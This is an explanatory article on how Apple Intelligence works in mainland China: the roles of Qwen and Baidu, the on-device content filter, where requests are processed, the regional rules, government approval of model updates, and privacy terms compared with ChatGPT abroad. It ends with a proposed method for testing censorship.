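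Siri has the improvements from Apple's 2024 features, but it cannot read the screen, search personal messages for an answer or complete tasks across several apps, all of which Siri AI was designed to do. The new Siri app is also missing, according to 凤凰网. Apple says on its support page that new features will stay unavailable in China while it works through regulatory requirements, so the Chinese version may fall further behind.

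### Whose models are they?

凤凰网 examined the wording of Apple's Chinese announcement. Apple described Apple Intelligence as a whole as running on generative models that Apple built, and said that it had added Qwen to some of the experiences. These are Siri, Writing Tools and visual intelligence. (Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*, wrote that there was no reliable information about which features use Qwen, but the announcement names them.)

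爱范儿 reports that the on-device model is Apple's own, customised for mainland users. It is probably the model Reuters described in August, which Apple trained with Alibaba's support. Reuters cited three people familiar with the project, and neither company commented. 爱范儿 noted at the time that Reuters did not say whether Apple had started from an existing model or, if so, whether that model was Qwen.

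Apple Intelligence and Qwen have separate filing numbers, but a company that modifies someone else's model and offers the result as its own service can need its own filing. "Apple's model" could therefore mean one that Apple trained from scratch or a modified version of Qwen. Hüber adds that Apple has not explained what part the model from the Reuters story plays in the announced features.

Alibaba's visible contribution is the online service. Apple uses several models for different tasks, rather than a single version of Qwen, and plans to keep updating them, according to 爱范儿's *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026).

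Baidu has a smaller role than earlier reports suggested. In November 2025, iTiger's *Apple (AAPL.US) Feedback Form Leak Suggests Apple Intelligence May Soon Launch*, an item in an investors' news feed, described Alibaba as moderating content and Baidu as supporting Siri and visual intelligence. In the approved version, Alibaba's Qwen works with Siri and answers questions about what the camera sees, while Baidu only finds matching images. Either the plan changed or the feed was wrong.

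### One request through the approved version

Suppose a user in Shanghai writes a blunt email telling their manager that this month's target is impossible, then asks Writing Tools for a more formal version. The on-device model rewrites it, as it would on a phone in Singapore.

The self-updating security component from the iOS 27 beta then probably checks the result. TechNode reported that, according to text in the beta, the phone would process requests itself and not send them to Apple or to the unnamed local company that supplies the component.

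An email about sales targets should pass. If the text contained a forbidden phrase, the phone would presumably withhold the result, but no published account describes what the user would see. Apple may also screen the email before the model reads it, since the national standard requires providers to check what users enter.

The user then starts again and asks Qwen to write a more tactful email. They must first have turned on the Qwen extension and signed in. 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026) reports that the phone indicates that Qwen will handle the task. The phone sends the request to a server, where a Qwen model writes the email, and the result appears in Writing Tools, so the user doesn't have to open another app.

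Alibaba has to control what Qwen produces because it provides a public AI service. It is not known whether the phone's filter checks Qwen's answer a second time.

Siri works a little differently because it decides when a question would suit Qwen. If a user asks for a three-day travel plan for Kunming, for example, Siri asks for permission before passing the request on. 爱范儿 found that for errands such as shopping or sending a parcel, Siri can open the Qwen app, which connects to services such as Taobao and SF Express. The user has then left Apple's extension, so the Qwen app's privacy terms may apply instead.

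### Do requests go to Chinese servers?

MacDailyNews writes, without giving a source, that cloud requests go through Chinese servers "rather than Apple's Private Cloud Compute". This is probably true, but it makes the Chinese version sound more different from the foreign one than it is.

Apple's own features may not send any requests to the cloud. 爱范儿 reports that all the first features run on the device, that personal data need not go to Apple's servers and that Apple cannot access it. Qwen runs on servers but, like ChatGPT abroad, does not run on Private Cloud Compute, so a user who sends a question to Qwen is not losing a protection that ChatGPT users have.

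The claim that everything else stays on the phone needs checking. When Dittmar and colleagues tested a Mac, it used Private Cloud Compute for summaries on request and suggested email replies. The Chinese version includes both functions. Apple may have moved them to the device, which newer local models could make possible, or 爱范儿 may have described the design too simply. According to 凤凰网, Apple's announcement does not explain how the phone and the servers divide the work or where they process the data.

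A tester could find out by putting an iPhone in flight mode and asking it to summarize a long document. If a summary still appears, the phone generated it. If the request fails, a record of the phone's connections would show which company's server it had tried to reach.

The evidence about where Qwen's servers are located is indirect. 老铁说股 (2026), in *苹果AI国行采用端云协同，数据境内闭环合规*, a self-published post on Sina's finance site, claims that long documents go to Alibaba Cloud servers in China and that all data stays in the mainland. The post is only a few lines long, cites no sources and is written to reassure readers. A better reason to believe the claim is that Alibaba already runs Qwen as a filed service for the mainland, and sending Chinese users' requests abroad would be subject to the rules on exporting personal data.

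### What happens when the phone leaves China?

A phone bought in mainland China will keep the Chinese version abroad. MacDailyNews reports this, again without a source, but 爱范儿 gives more detailed rules that agree with it.

Under those rules, a phone bought in the mainland gets the Chinese version. A phone bought elsewhere also gets it if it is in the mainland and either uses an Apple account registered there or has no account signed in. A visitor from Singapore with a Singaporean account should keep the foreign version in Shanghai, but might lose it by signing out.

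Until now, the region code has blocked Apple Intelligence on mainland phones wherever they are used. After the launch, it will determine which version they run. For example, an iPhone bought in Shanghai will run Apple Intelligence in London for the first time, but with Qwen and, presumably, the Chinese filter.

The rules are less clear for phones bought abroad. 爱范儿 writes that anyone who has the Chinese version keeps it after leaving the country. Read literally, this would include someone who uses a mainland account on a phone bought in Singapore and takes it to Shanghai for a week. The article does not explain whether such a phone ever switches back.

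In February 2025, Bloomberg described a narrower requirement, under which only devices bought in China had to use local models, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. Apple's support page does not yet describe the new arrangement and still explains which phones cannot use Apple Intelligence.

### Who can change the models and the filter?

*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* cites an October Bloomberg report that Apple needs the Chinese government's approval for ongoing updates to the AI models. The article's summary of the report does not specify which authority reviews the updates, or whether it reviews all of them or only major ones.

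The procedure seems less demanding than a new filing. Qwen's filing number on the iPhone licence appears to date from 2023, and Alibaba has released new generations of the model since then, so the authorities have evidently not required a new number each time. They may instead want notice of changes, or new test results for larger changes.

Changes to the filter may go through a separate, faster route. Under the plan 9to5Mac described in June 2025, officials could request changes through Alibaba. The text TechNode reported does not name Alibaba as the filter's supplier, although it is an obvious candidate.

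If the filter updates itself, a ban on a new phrase could reach millions of phones without a new model or a new version of iOS. A keyword list can change overnight, while a new model takes time to train and test. The government's power to approve model updates would then mostly affect how current the Chinese version is, while its influence over the list would affect what people can write day to day. Nobody has published the list or shown how often it changes.

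Apple has confirmed little of this. It acknowledges on its support page that regulation holds back new features. Apple also wrote the text in the iOS 27 beta, but companies sometimes change or remove such text before release. No report quotes Apple confirming that the government approves model updates or explaining what the filter blocks.

### How private is it?

Apple's strongest privacy protection is to process requests on the phone. If 爱范儿's account is right, the Chinese version is in one respect more private than the foreign one, because it produces summaries on the device that a phone elsewhere might send to Private Cloud Compute. Those summaries may be worse, since a phone has to run a smaller model than a server can.

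TechNode reports that the text in the iOS 27 beta adds the qualification that Apple collects information anonymously and shares it in aggregate, but does not specify what the information is or who receives it. Both a count of how often the filter blocked something and ordinary crash statistics would fit that description.

Qwen has its own terms, and users choose whether to turn it on and what to share. 爱范儿 reports that the iPhone arrangement keeps the ban on training that was in Apple's withdrawn Mac guide and also rules out advertising and behavioural tracking.

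| | ChatGPT abroad | Qwen in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the user turns it on | Yes | Yes |
| Use without signing in | Yes | Apparently not |
| Training on requests | Not allowed without an account; OpenAI's own policies apply to signed-in users | Not allowed |
| Storing requests | Not allowed without an account, unless the law requires it | No limit reported |

The reported terms on training are better for Qwen users than for people signed in to ChatGPT, but Qwen users don't get the anonymity that ChatGPT users have without an account. In every description of the Chinese version, users sign in with either a Qwen account or an Apple account. Users who choose the Apple account can hide their email address from Alibaba, but Alibaba could still link their requests to one another.

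Alibaba must also be storing at least some requests, because people who sign in with a Qwen account can look up their history in the Qwen app. A ban on training does not prevent that storage. Sign-in may also help Alibaba count each user's violations, as the national standard requires.

Lovejoy is more pessimistic in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*. He argues that China permits only Chinese models, probably so that the government can monitor how people use them, and that Apple's usual protections are therefore unlikely to apply. He sees the need for a Qwen account as a significant sign of this.

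Parts of this argument are wrong. The Interim Measures do not require Chinese models, although Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* also reports such a requirement. Lovejoy compares Qwen with Private Cloud Compute, but Qwen's equivalent abroad is ChatGPT. He also calls the features Siri AI, which China is not getting. He wrote in August, before reports that iPhone users could sign in through Apple.

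His underlying worry is still reasonable. Alibaba's servers must read a request to answer it, and a contract between Apple and Alibaba cannot override a lawful demand from the authorities. OpenAI is also subject to legal demands, but the two countries differ in what the state can lawfully ask for and how easily a company can refuse. The risk is small for a user who asks Qwen to polish a shopping list and greater for a lawyer who asks it to summarise a client's file.

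The terms for Baidu are even less clear. Visual search has to send Baidu a picture or some description of it, and the reported ban on training applies only to requests to Qwen. A photo of a street can contain faces, number plates and the user's location. None of the accounts of Apple's announcement covers how long Baidu may keep such pictures.

### Has anyone tested the censorship?

No one appears to have published a test of how the beta handles politically sensitive subjects. 爱范儿 tried everyday tasks on a single iPhone 16 Pro, but it did not ask about subjects censored in China or give refusal rates.

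Apple's adapted model has presumably passed the refusal tests in the national standard, which gives a rough idea of how it would behave. But those tests consist of questions, whereas people will mostly give Apple's model their own text to edit. A model could refuse to answer a question about a banned subject but still proofread an essay about it.

A tester could give the same few hundred texts to a phone bought in Shanghai and one bought in Singapore, both set to Simplified Chinese. Some texts would be politically sensitive, and others would match them in length and style but cover harmless subjects. The tester would ask each phone to proofread, rewrite and summarise every text, first without Qwen and then with it. If the Shanghai phone failed more often only on the sensitive texts, the cause would very likely be the Chinese model or the filter. Repeating the test a month later on the same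 version of iOS could show whether the filter had changed.
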